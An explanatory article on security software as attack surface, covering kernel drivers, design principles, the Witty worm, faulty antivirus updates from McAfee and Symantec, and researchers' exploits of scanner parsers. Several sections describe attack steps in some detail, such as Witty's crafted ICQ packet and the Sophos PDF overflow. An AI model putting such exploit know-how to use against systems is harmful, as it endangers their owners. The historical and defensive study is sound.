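# Security tools as attack surface, from antivirus exploits to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

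## Why protective software needs deep access to a computer

Security software exists to protect a computer or a network. Antivirus programs look for malicious files and remove them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products record activity on a computer, look for signs of attack and can intervene. Firewalls and mail filters do similar work at the edge of a network, often as dedicated devices called security appliances. All of these can be called safeguard components.

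Each security tool also enlarges the system's attack surface, the places where an attacker can feed data or commands to it. Protective software is a tempting target because it usually reads hostile data, holds high privileges and updates itself. Faults in it can be very expensive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the EDR vendor CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Organisations now put similar software around AI models, which raises the same questions. There are good reasons for most of this access, though, and they begin with how a processor keeps programs apart.

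### Kernel mode, user mode and the SYSTEM account

A processor running Windows works in one of two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows gives each a private range of memory addresses so that one program cannot alter another's data. If a program crashes, the rest of the system keeps running, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. The core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in kernel mode, as do many drivers, the add-on modules that operate hardware or monitor the system. All kernel-mode code shares a single address space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can damage data belonging to the kernel or to another driver. A kernel-mode driver that crashes also crashes the whole machine. Cisco Talos, a security research group, points out that Windows stops on purpose to prevent further damage, and the user sees the "Blue Screen of Death".

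*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described the division between privileged and ordinary programs as a single "privileged state bit" in the processor. One program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on and controls which part of memory every other program can reach. A user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor in the same step, at a planned entry point. User programs can therefore request privileged operations, but only the supervisor's code can carry them out. A kernel driver runs with the supervisor's privileges.

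On Windows, the privileges of the account a program runs under are separate from the processor mode it runs in. Many security services run in user mode under an account called SYSTEM, or LocalSystem. A crash there normally ends only the service. But according to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*, the account has extensive privileges on the machine, counts as an administrator and acts as the computer itself on the network. An attacker who takes over a SYSTEM service can therefore read, change or delete almost anything without touching the kernel. Microsoft's *Using the LocalSystem Account as a Service Logon Account* warns developers that bugs in such a service can damage the system, and that on a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts, they can damage the entire network.

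A typical antivirus product installs one or more kernel drivers and runs a user-mode service that does much of the work of detecting and removing malware and often downloads updates.

### Why vendors install kernel drivers

A week after the 2024 outage, Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explained why security vendors, including Microsoft, run code in the kernel. One reason is that kernel drivers can monitor what programs do. Windows can notify a driver whenever a process starts, and a special type called a filter driver can watch every file that a program creates, changes or deletes.

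Forshaw (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes how Windows filter drivers work. When a program asks for a file, Windows passes the request down a stack of drivers. A filter driver attaches to that stack and registers for certain kinds of request. It can pass a request on untouched, alter it, alter the reply, or answer it directly with a success or an error. If it returns an error, the program does not get the file. The driver watches and blocks requests from the same position, so it would be hard to grant one power without the other. Microsoft's own scanning engine uses such a filter to intercept all file activity on the machine, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*.

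Protective software also needs deep access so that it can start before malware does. Malware that loads first can hide from the scanner, as rootkits (malware built to conceal itself deep in the system) do. Since Windows 8, Microsoft has therefore offered Early Launch Antimalware, which starts a security vendor's driver before other third-party components and lets it control which later boot drivers load.

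Security software also needs deep access to keep attackers from turning it off. Intruders who gain administrator rights will first try to stop the antivirus service, which Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* calls the "single point of failure" for protection on a machine. Windows 8.1 introduced protected services in response. Once a vendor launches its service as protected, Windows loads only trusted, signed code into it, unprotected programs cannot write to its memory, and even an administrator cannot stop it. The service runs in user mode, but to qualify for this protection the vendor must install an early-launch driver, which runs in the kernel.

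Microsoft also lists speed as a reason to run in the kernel, mainly for products that inspect heavy network traffic, but considers it a weaker reason because vendors can do much of that work outside the kernel. The one drawback it gives is reduced resilience, since kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can. Microsoft advises vendors to keep a minimal sensor in the kernel and move updating and content parsing into user mode. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that the company has since begun working with vendors on a platform for running whole products in user mode.

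Windows offers no way to shield a program from antivirus software, because malware would use the same shield. Raymond Chen (2026) explained this in *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn't terminate my custom service?*, responding to a customer who wanted to protect an important program from the antivirus software on its servers. Even if the antivirus software could not end the program, it could still keep the program from getting any processor time.

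### Why a scanner reads everything

To check a file, a scanner has to work out what is in it. It does this with parsers, which are pieces of code that read data in a given format and work out its structure. Unlike a word processor, which needs parsers only for the few formats its users open, a scanner needs them for every format in which an attacker might hide something, including formats nobody in the organisation has used for years.

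Tavis Ormandy (2016), also of Project Zero, describes the work needed to scan a file. Some programs have been compressed by tools called packers and no longer look like the originals. Antivirus vendors write a dedicated unpacker for each of the common packers. For the rare ones, they build an emulator, which imitates a computer closely enough to process the suspect program. Office documents also take work to scan. To reach a macro embedded in a PowerPoint file, the scanner has to get through a container that resembles a small file system, then the streams inside it, then the records inside those. Ormandy considers unpackers and emulators extremely hard to make safe.

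Much of this happens before anyone opens the file. A filter driver intercepts the file as it arrives, so an email attachment can reach the parser while the message is still unread. Microsoft (2017), in an advisory about a flaw in its own engine, listed other routes: a web page that the user merely views, an instant message, or an upload to a server that hosts other people's content. Real-time protection scans these files automatically, and turning it off mostly just delays the attack until the next scheduled scan.

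New malware appears constantly, so the scanner needs constant updates. According to the same advisory, Microsoft usually updates the malware definitions three times a day and the engine once a month. The built-in updater installs a new engine within 48 hours of release, typically with no action by the customer. Few customers could examine changes at that rate.

### What designers asked of a protection mechanism in the 1970s

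Fifty years ago, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and an antivirus product looks strange by those standards. Three of the principles matter most for this subject.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives a reason specific to security. People notice ordinary bugs when they use a program, but they don't notice a bug that allows unwanted access, because normal users never try to get in that way. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code, line by line if necessary, which is practical only when the code is short.

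Least privilege means that every program should run with only the rights it needs to do its job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and the person refused will complain, whereas a mistake in a system that lists what to exclude tends to let something through unnoticed. A scanner that searches for known malware works by exclusion. Windows also lets an administrator list the approved programs and block the rest, but somebody has to keep that list up to date.

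Refusing access can also be unsafe, however. Engineers say that a safeguard fails open if it lets everything through when it stops working, and fails closed if it blocks everything. Failing closed protects secrets, but Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count denial of use as a security violation and give crashing a system as an example. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot come in through it, but the people inside still need it in a fire.

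The two men wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, and that a design that breaks one deserves a careful review. It is fair to treat antivirus software the same way, since it breaks several of the principles for reasons that its history made hard to avoid.

A stricter test came from a study for the United States Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

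1. The system always invokes it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that unless the security mechanism is small enough to verify, nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. The study tested GCOS III, an operating system of the time, against all three, and the system failed. Its supervisor code ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, and the system was too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

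Anderson added a rule that any programs the check does not cover belong to the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. That apparatus was later called the trusted computing base, meaning all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. A security product with a kernel driver becomes part of the trusted computing base when the customer installs it. Anderson was also pessimistic about adding security to a finished system, which is roughly what antivirus vendors do.

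### An archive scanner as an example

For example, a scanner that runs as SYSTEM may check a compressed archive, such as a ZIP file, that arrives by email. When the mail program saves the archive to disk, the filter driver intercepts the operation and alerts the scanning service. The service reads the archive's header and unpacks the first file. If that file is another archive, the service unpacks it too and passes any document inside to the document parser. If nothing looks malicious, the driver lets the mail program proceed.

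An antivirus engine estimates whether content is harmful instead of looking up who may access it, so it is not a full reference monitor. But it does well on the requirement that the system always invoke it, because its driver checks every file. It also resists tampering fairly well, at least by a program that tries to stop the service from outside.

An archive parser can be exploited if it trusts the file size given in the archive's header. For example, the header might list a file's unpacked size as 1,000 bytes when the archive actually holds 5,000. A parser that doesn't compare the two reserves space for 1,000 bytes and copies in all 5,000. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who has chosen them well can make the service run them as instructions with SYSTEM privileges. *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (Stevens, 2018) explains that Microsoft's scanner is at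 risk because parsing many formats takes a lot of code, which means many potential bugs, and that code runs in a process with high privileges.

If the scanner has a bug, an attacker can reach it with any file they can get onto the machine, because the system runs the scanner on every file.

In 2018, Microsoft applied the principle of least privilege to its antivirus program by dividing it into a part that must have full rights and a part that can run in a sandbox, a closed-off process with very few rights. The riskiest jobs, scanning untrusted input and expanding containers, moved into the sandbox. Cleaning infected files stayed outside, with high privileges, because an attacker who hijacked the sandbox could otherwise have used the cleaning step to alter programs. Microsoft's documentation still tells administrators to turn on the sandbox by setting a machine-wide variable and restarting.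 The division gives the riskiest code fewer rights and leaves less code with full rights, but part of the program still needs them.

### Four ways in which a safeguard causes harm

A safeguard can do damage in four ways: an attacker exploits a flaw in it, it fails by itself, someone misdirects its authority, or an attacker compromises its supplier. Missing an attack is a separate problem, because the safeguard has failed to help but has not done the damage itself.

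The archive scanner is an example of an exploited flaw. An attacker sends data that the security tool mishandles and gains whatever rights the tool had. Firewalls and other appliances can be attacked the same way, and unlike the scanner, they are often exposed directly to the internet.

Security software can fail without an attacker. A driver may crash, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, or a new definition may produce a false positive, in which the scanner mistakes harmless data for an attack. If that data is a file Windows needs to start, a scanner with permission to delete it can disable the machine even while working as its programmers intended.

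Misdirected authority occurs when someone tricks or steers a security tool into using its real powers on the wrong target, which can happen without a crash or memory error. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses rights the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. Chen's customer worried that users might, by accident or on purpose, turn the antivirus software on a program the company needed. The customer could ask the antivirus vendor to exempt the program, but then real malware might pass itself off as that program. Chen leaves that trade-off to the customer.

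A compromised supplier is the hardest case for customers to anticipate, because the harmful code arrives through a channel they trust. Anderson wrote in 1972 that as long as the manufacturer maintains the software, nobody can guarantee that it contains no "trap doors", hidden ways around the security controls. He proposed that people with security clearances write the critical modules in a controlled environment. Commercial customers have no comparable safeguard, and they accept several updates a day.

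These failures have different causes and need different remedies. A sandbox limits the damage from an exploited parser but does not protect against a malicious update signed by the vendor's own systems. A staged rollout, in which a vendor sends an update to a small group of machines before the rest, can catch an update that crashes computers, but it will not find a parsing bug that has gone unnoticed in the engine for ten years.

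## A worm in a firewall product and updates that disabled Windows, 2004 to 2010

### The Witty worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone opening a file. The first widespread worm to attack a security product began spreading on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time. It was named Witty because its code contained the phrase "insert witty message here". It infected only computers running BlackICE or RealSecure, products of the American company Internet Security Systems (ISS).

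A conventional personal firewall of the time allowed or blocked each packet (a small unit of network data) based on its address and port number. The ISS products also inspected packet contents for signs of known attacks (Weaver and Ellis, *Analyzing the Attacker*, 2004). All of ISS's products at the time shared the code for this, the Protocol Analysis Module. To detect attacks on messaging software, the module parsed several instant-messaging protocols, including that of ICQ, a popular chat program (Internet Security Systems, *Vulnerability in ICQ Parsing in ISS Products*, 2004).

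The ICQ parser had a flaw, which the security company eEye found. Its advisory, Maiffret (2004), in *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability*, lets a reader follow an attack step by step:

1. The attacker sends one packet over UDP, a protocol that needs no prior connection, and labels it as coming from port 4000.
2. The module assumes that any UDP packet from port 4000 is a reply from an ICQ server and hands it to the ICQ parser.
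3. The packet contains two smaller replies, one announcing that a user is online and one giving that user's details. Together they lead the parser to process the user's nickname, first name, last name and email address.
4. The parser copies each of these into a space of 512 bytes without checking its length, much like the faulty archive parser described earlier. An overlong entry overwrites the address at which the processor should continue when the routine ends.
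5. The processor continues at an address the attacker has chosen, which leads to code inside the packet. That code runs with SYSTEM privileges.

The ISS products ran their ICQ parser whether or not any program was listening for the packet, so the victim did not need to use ICQ, according to *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005). Strict settings did not help, since eEye took over a copy of BlackICE in its "paranoid" configuration. Computers without ISS software ignored the packet because they lacked the parser, so only machines running this security software were at risk.

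eEye had told ISS about the flaw on 8 March, and both companies published it on 18 March. eEye's message went out at 15:57 Pacific time. The worm appeared at about 20:45 the next day, less than 29 hours later. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called this the shortest known interval between the disclosure of a flaw and a worm that used it. Earlier worms had taken several weeks. Weaver and Ellis date the repaired versions of BlackICE and RealSecure to 9 March, but ISS's own alert of 18 March still listed the fixes for two BlackICE products as coming soon. Some customers who read the alert promptly may have had nothing to install.

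Shannon and Moore worked at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego that operates a "network telescope", a block of about 1/256 of all internet addresses. Almost no real computers use these addresses, so nearly all the traffic that arrives there is stray or hostile. Witty chose its targets at random, so the telescope caught roughly one in every 256 packets the worm sent. The researchers counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. After about 45 minutes, the worm had reached most of the machines it could infect, a total they estimated at no more than 12,000. In *Witty once more*, a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought that figure was too low because the worm wrecked many machines before the telescope could detect them, and others were behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing packets.

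Even so, Witty was small for a widespread worm. The next smallest had infected about ten times as many computers. After Witty, users of less common software could no longer assume they were fairly safe from worms.

It was also the first widespread worm to damage its hosts deliberately. After sending 20,000 copies of itself, it wrote about 64 kilobytes of data from the ISS module's own program file to a random place on the hard disk. It repeated this cycle until the machine crashed. Within twelve hours half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the damaged disks.

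The worm infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, more than a single copy guessing addresses at random should have found. Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker had a list of targets or already controlled the first machines. Kumar and his colleagues traced 110 early victims to one US military installation and suspected an ISS insider.

Errata Security (2014), a security blog, offers a more convincing explanation, which is that the worm probably reached network sensors first because they monitored so much traffic. Some ISS products worked as such sensors, reading all the traffic to a block of addresses instead of only their own. A sensor monitoring 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random packet as a PC with one address, and the US Army ran many of these sensors. The blog tested this explanation using scraps of memory that each copy of the worm picked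 up and passed on to later copies. If the attacker had infected a hundred machines directly, about a hundred different scraps should have been in circulation, but there were only two.

Shannon and Moore concluded that a system that depends on users to apply patches was "not viable". The victims had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect by buying firewalls, but they had only about a day to hear of the flaw and install a fix. Shannon and Moore called for better software and for defences that work without the user. Automatic updates are one such defence. Antivirus vendors already delivered their malware definitions that way, and several of them caused failures by sending out faulty updates.

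### Why a signature file can be as dangerous as new code

An antivirus product receives code updates, which change the program, and data updates, which change the signature file. This file, also called the definitions, holds the patterns the program uses to recognise malware. McAfee, one of the largest vendors, called its signature files DATs and released them almost daily.

Customers handled program patches and signature files very differently. In the *Release Notes* for a later program patch, McAfee strongly recommended that customers try it on test and pilot groups before installing it everywhere. Rothman (2010), in *Who DAT McAfee Fail?*, estimated that the vast majority of users installed signature files automatically with no testing. They did so because testing would have delayed protection against the newest malware. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Prince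 (2010), in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, that full testing of every signature file had been common five years earlier, but he did not think customers needed to go back to it.

A new signature file can change which files an antivirus program deletes or quarantines, even though the program itself stays the same. Adding a pattern that matches a vital Windows file therefore has the same result as adding an instruction to delete it. Whether an update contains data or code is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows in 2024 was also a content update.

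In May 2007, a new signature file for Symantec's Norton Antivirus misidentified two Windows components, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a Trojan horse called Haxdoor, according to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007). The error affected certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. Norton quarantined the files, moving them where Windows could not use them, and the computer showed a blue screen at its next restart. Owners had to replace the files from a restore CD, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Symantec AV problem on XP SP2 Simplified Chinese*.

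Nobody established how many machines failed. Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* cited reported counts ranging from 7,000 to the millions given by China's state news agency. A lawyer in Guangdong sued Symantec for about $213, according to Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007).

McAfee's signature file 4715 quarantined or deleted Microsoft Excel and other common programs, according to eWeek's *McAfee Scrambles to Contain Virus Definition Gaffe*. In July 2009 another signature file crashed computers running an old version of McAfee's scanner, according to Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009).

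### McAfee's signature file 5958

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released signature file 5958, which included a pattern for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system programs. The pattern also matched the genuine svchost.exe on Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the newest version of XP. Windows runs many of its background services inside svchost.exe, including some that networking depends on. When McAfee's scanner quarantined or deleted the file, the computer lost its network connection and restarted repeatedly.

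eWeek reported that McAfee first said companies were safe if they had left the "Scan Processes on Enable" setting off, as it was by default. Some customers took this as an attempt to blame them. One objected in the comments under Rothman's article, and Rothman accepted that older versions of the product had no way to turn the feature off.

CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported that the failure led about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals to stop treating emergency-room patients without traumas and to postpone some elective operations. Kentucky state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, and the National Science Foundation's headquarters lost computer access.

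McAfee would not say how many machines were affected, only that the problem had hit less than half of one per cent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses as high as 300,000 machines, which would be half of one per cent of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected. A count of customers can mislead because one customer may own many PCs. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that 50,000 went down at a single multinational company.

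McAfee released a corrected file, 5959, the same day, but computers without a network connection could not download it. Many companies managed their McAfee software through a central tool, ePolicy Orchestrator. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted that this tool appeared to have spread the bad file faster and could not undo the damage because it could no longer reach the machines.

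Technicians therefore had to go from PC to PC. *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), from the television station ABC11, reproduced McAfee's support article. Under its instructions, technicians had to download a repair tool on a working computer and carry it to each broken one on a disc or USB stick. If the tool would not run, they had to start the machine in safe mode, in which Windows loads only the essentials. The tool suppressed the false detection, then restored svchost.exe from one of Windows' spare copies or, if there was none, from quarantine. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated that the work took about 30 minutes per machine. At that rate, the multinational with 50,000 broken PCs needed about 25,000 hours of labour.

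McAfee's account of the cause changed within days. At first the company said the new detection had passed its quality testing. An executive, Barry McPherson, then apologised and said that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through, according to ITBusiness.ca.

A McAfee engineer gave customers a fuller explanation in May, which someone present described in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). The engineer said a colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match the systems of a government defence customer. Nobody restored the standard set-up, and the altered one hid the problem with Service Pack 3. If this account is right, both of McAfee's earlier statements were true. The file had passed its tests, but the tests no longer represented the computers that most needed checking. Pescatore advised customers to install each update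 on a standard company PC and restart it, which suggests that a simple test would have found the fault.

The engineer also admitted that McAfee had no quick way to withdraw a bad file, because it distributed copies through many mirror servers. On the first day, the company had said that it quickly removed the file from all its download servers.

### What McAfee promised in 2010

McAfee offered to reimburse home users' reasonable repair costs. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) described this as unusual for damage from a false positive. McAfee also offered business customers a free one-year subscription to a service that checked their security set-up. Its chief executive expected the failure to cost the company at least one or two cents per share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update* (2010).

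The engineer's briefing and McPherson's apology also contained a long list of technical promises:

- Every signature file would pass through three rounds of testing, in the main laboratory, a second laboratory and McAfee's own IT department.
- Automated controls would prevent anyone from leaving the test environment in an altered state, and outside auditors would check quality more often.
- Artemis, McAfee's online database of file fingerprints, would hold a list of critical system files that the scanner must leave alone.
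- Customers could send in a copy of their standard PC set-up, and McAfee would test updates on it.
- Customers would find it easier to return to an earlier signature file, even in difficult conditions.
- McAfee would warn customers faster when something went wrong.
- Machines with a single fixed function and little exposure to malware would no longer need the latest signatures.

Trend Micro, another antivirus vendor, had already promised more testing after a faulty signature file overloaded its customers' processors in 2005, according to CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch*. The Artemis safety net later failed too, when a fault on its servers caused false positives, according to a McAfee notice that a reader posted under an article by Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute. The reader added that the repair tools did not work on machines that had already shut down.

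The list did not include a staged rollout by McAfee itself. The company's advice left this to customers, who could test each file on a few machines first or delay it and let others find the faults. Some already did this. One reader told the SANS Internet Storm Center that his organisation sent each file to a small pilot group and then to the rest in tiers, so that a faulty file would not hit every machine at once. But testing took staff time, and McAfee released its files at irregular hours. Customers asked for a feature that would hold each new file on test machines for a few hours and then release it automatically.

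Delaying updates has a different weakness. The 404 Tech Support writer asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" Waiting protects a company only if someone else installs the file first and reports any problems. A vendor can decide who goes first by staging the rollout, but in 2010 McAfee's customers had to arrange that themselves.

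## Flaws in antivirus scanners, 2005 to 2018

### Seven products at Black Hat

In 2005 the researchers Alex Wheeler and Neel Mehta showed that antivirus scanners had the same kind of flaw that the Witty worm had exploited in a firewall the year before. The flaw was usually in the code that extracts the contents of archives and packed programs. Mehta worked for Internet Security Systems, whose products Witty had infected. He told CRN that the aim was to "state the severity of the threat" (*Hackers Looking Hard For Anti-virus Software Vulnerabilities*).

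In *Owning Anti-Virus*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Wheeler and Mehta described flaws in products from Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro, Computer Associates, F-Secure and Sophos, and in the open-source scanner ClamAV. In all seven, an attacker could remotely take over the machine with system-level rights, without a password and without the user opening anything.

The two had no access to the vendors' source code, so they read the compiled programs, found the routines that reserve memory and copy data, and traced which numbers in a scanned file reached those routines. In one of the errors they showed, the scanner reads a length from the file, adds 24 bytes for its own use and reserves that much memory. It then reads in data up to the original length. A 32-bit number cannot go above 4,294,967,295, so if the file gives that length, adding 24 takes the total past the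 limit and it starts again from zero. The scanner reserves only 23 bytes, then copies in as much as the file holds.

Different vendors made the same mistakes. F-Secure and Trend Micro had written their code separately, yet both failed to check the length of a file name in the header of archives in ARJ, an old compression format. Trend Micro's scanner wrote the excess data into kernel memory. McAfee had a signature that recognised malformed archives in LHA, another old format, but an attack using one still worked if the file was also formatted as a Windows program.

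The antivirus industry was not very alarmed. In *Black Hat round-up*, written for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, Lee (2005) thought the vendors had probably already patched the holes. Lee added that the speakers themselves considered antivirus software well written on the whole, with fewer such flaws than other systems, and knew of no worm that had exploited an antivirus product. The point about worms was fair at the time, but other researchers' later findings weakened the claim about quality.

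### Ormandy's examination of Sophos

Tavis Ormandy, the Google researcher cited above on unpackers, published two papers on the British vendor Sophos in a private capacity. For the first, *Sophail* (2011), he reverse-engineered version 9.5 of Sophos Antivirus for Windows, using only tools that any attacker could get, and compared what he found with the company's marketing.

| What Sophos advertised | What Ormandy found |
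|---|---|
| Virus patterns that also catch other members of the same virus family | Many patterns matched trivial code, or code that the virus never ran |
| Protection against buffer overflows, in which data spills out of the memory reserved for it | It worked only on versions of Windows before Vista, and only for a list of popular programs |
| "Behavioral Genotype" technology that stops threats nobody has seen before | The scanner tagged each file with simple characteristics, such as the Windows functions it used, and looked for suspicious combinations |
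| "Advanced emulation technology" for viruses that change their form | The emulator ran a program for about 500 processor cycles, so a virus that idled for that long escaped |

Most of Sophos's virus patterns relied on CRC32, a checksum designed to catch accidental errors in data. An attacker can easily construct data with any chosen CRC32 value, and so could make harmless files that Sophos would report as viruses. Sophos also protected its signature files with a weak cipher of its own, hid the key inside the product and sent the files over unencrypted connections.

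Sophos replied that the cipher was meant only to garble its updates, not to keep data secret, according to Computerworld. But in *Sophos Antivirus Review*, sent to a security mailing list, Ormandy (2011) said the company had promised to phase out the cipher, redesign the overflow protection and introduce "a real authentication scheme".

The second paper, from November 2012, moved from design to working attacks. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) listed eight problems from it and gave them a severity score of 9.7 out of 10. Four were in the parsers for Visual Basic programs, CAB archives, RAR archives and PDF documents. The CAB parser reserved 32,768 bytes for a block of data, but the block's header could specify a size of up to 65,535 bytes. Another problem let an ordinary user gain SYSTEM rights, because the Sophos updater loaded code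 from a folder that any user could write to.

The other three problems weakened programs that Sophos had not written. Since Vista, Windows has supported address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads a program's code at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who hijacks the program does not know where to find useful instructions. The Sophos overflow protection did nothing on these newer versions of Windows, but Sophos still loaded its module into almost every running program, always at the same address. Attackers could therefore find known code at a known address even in a browser that used ASLR correctly. Sophos also undid a restriction that Internet Explorer placed on its web-page process. The page that Sophos displayed when it blocked a website had a flaw that let a malicious site read the user's webmail or bank pages.

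A Sophos product manager told Ormandy the company had left ASLR out of the module "for performance reasons". Sophos later said this was a misunderstanding and not the view of its security team.

Ormandy's second *Sophail* paper describes one attack from start to finish. A PDF file can contain an encrypted section and specify the length of its key. Sophos reserved five bytes for the key but copied in as many as the file specified, up to 255 in Ormandy's example. The excess overwrote the address at which the processor should continue. The data that landed there was the parser's running count of objects in the document, so an attacker could not choose the bytes directly. Ormandy instead built a PDF with enough objects to raise the count to the exact number, almost a million, that would send the processor to a useful piece of Sophos's code. The attack depended on knowing that code's address,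 which Sophos had not randomised.

Ormandy's finished attack worked on a fully updated Mac and ran as root, the Mac and Linux counterpart of SYSTEM. The victim only had to receive the email containing the PDF. The Sophos kernel module held up every file operation until the scanner approved it. Once hijacked, the scanner stopped approving operations and the whole computer froze, so the attack had to switch off real-time scanning before doing anything else.

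Sophos confirmed all the reported flaws within days and held several conference calls with Ormandy, but its repairs took longer. The company first estimated six months to correct the permissions on the updater's folder, which Ormandy considered a one-line change, and cut the estimate to two months only after negotiation. It wanted until early 2013 to fix another flaw, which Ormandy could already exploit. By the time the paper appeared, Sophos had patched most of the flaws. Prince (2012) reported in *Security Researcher Finds Critical Flaws in Sophos Anti-Virus Engine* that Sophos planned to release the remaining fixes on 28 November, thanked Ormandy for his responsible approach and had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

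Ormandy advised customers to keep Sophos off any important system. This advice was harsh, and the two papers cover only Sophos, so on their own they cannot show that it was worse than its competitors.

### Koret's survey of engines

Joxean Koret, a Spanish researcher at the security company COSEINC, tested about 17 antivirus engines or products, mostly in spare time, and reported flaws in 14 of them in the 2014 talk *Breaking Antivirus Software*. In a later version of the talk, Koret reported flaws in 16 out of about 19.

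The main method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered files and noting which ones crash it. Koret ran the engines on Linux, on no more than ten machines, and started from ordinary test files and programs compressed with many different packers. The results varied widely:

- BitDefender's engine crashed more than 1,500 times, from seven different bugs.
- F-Prot showed four bugs after two or three hours, all apparently exploitable.
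- ClamAV ran for about two weeks and produced one crash, which Koret could not reproduce. A manual search turned up a file that sent it into an endless loop.
- F-Secure's scanner did not crash at all, although one archive made it use up to 4 gigabytes of memory.

Several other companies, including F-Secure, G Data and Qihoo 360, built BitDefender's engine into their products and so inherited its bugs.

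Koret also found that vendors had switched off operating system defences. Panda, like Sophos, loaded modules without ASLR into every program. While running their emulators, several engines also disabled the defence that stops the processor from running data as code. An attacker could exploit this with a ZIP archive of two files, the first to start the emulator and the second to carry out the attack while the defence was off. Payer (2014), who took notes at the talk, counted the missing ASLR and the unsafe modules among the worst practices it described.

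Updates were another weak point. The Russian product Dr.Web fetched its updates over an unencrypted connection and checked them with CRC32 instead of a digital signature. Anyone who could intercept traffic on the local network could replace the engine with a malicious one. Koret did this on Linux and gained full control.

"14 out of 17" is a loose figure, because Koret was not sure how many engines there had been and the count mixes complete takeovers with simple crashes and with flaws that only someone already using the machine could exploit. Koret also told few vendors in advance, arguing that large companies should pay for such research, so many of the flaws had no fix on the day of the talk. Some vendors then acted fast, and by the later version Dr.Web had repaired its updater, Kaspersky had added the missing randomisation, and F-Secure had fixed every bug in its own engine.

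A scanner needs high privileges to get hold of a file's contents, but not to examine them. In the talk, Koret advised vendors to pass the contents to a separate process with few privileges, so that an attacker who took over the parser would need another flaw to escape that process. Browsers and document readers already worked this way, but Koret knew of only two antivirus products that ran their dangerous code in a sandbox or emulator.

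### Symantec's unpacker in the kernel

Google's Project Zero then examined the large vendors' products. It sent Kaspersky dozens of reports of flaws, any one of which could lead to a complete takeover, and called some of the worst "simply too easy to exploit" (Google Project Zero, 2015). In June 2016 it published its findings on Symantec, which used the same engine in all its Symantec and Norton antivirus products.

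One of the flaws was in Symantec's code for unpacking programs compressed with early versions of a packer called ASPack. The header of a Windows program lists how much memory the program will occupy and how much data each of its sections contains. Symantec's unpacker reserved memory according to the first number and then copied in all of a section's data without checking that it would fit. To overflow the reserved memory, an attacker only had to write a header that listed a section as larger than the whole program.

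This flaw is almost identical to the one in the archive parser described earlier, except that Symantec ran its unpackers in the kernel on Windows. The excess data overwrote kernel memory, so even a failed attack could crash the machine. On Mac and Linux, the same bug let the attacker run code as root.

Symantec's filter driver passed every incoming file to the engine, so an email or a link was enough to trigger the bug. Ormandy judged that a worm could have spread this way and that an attacker could have taken over every computer in a company.

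A second flaw was in the PowerPoint parser, which read a presentation through a small buffer. Records of odd sizes could misalign the buffer, after which the parser rounded a read up and copied too much data. At first the attack worked only if the administrator had changed Symantec's detection setting from the default, "Automatic", to "Aggressive". Ormandy then scanned a collection of real PowerPoint files and noticed that a few of them made the automatic setting switch to aggressive. Copying one unusual compressed object from those files into the attack file made the attack work every time on a default installation.

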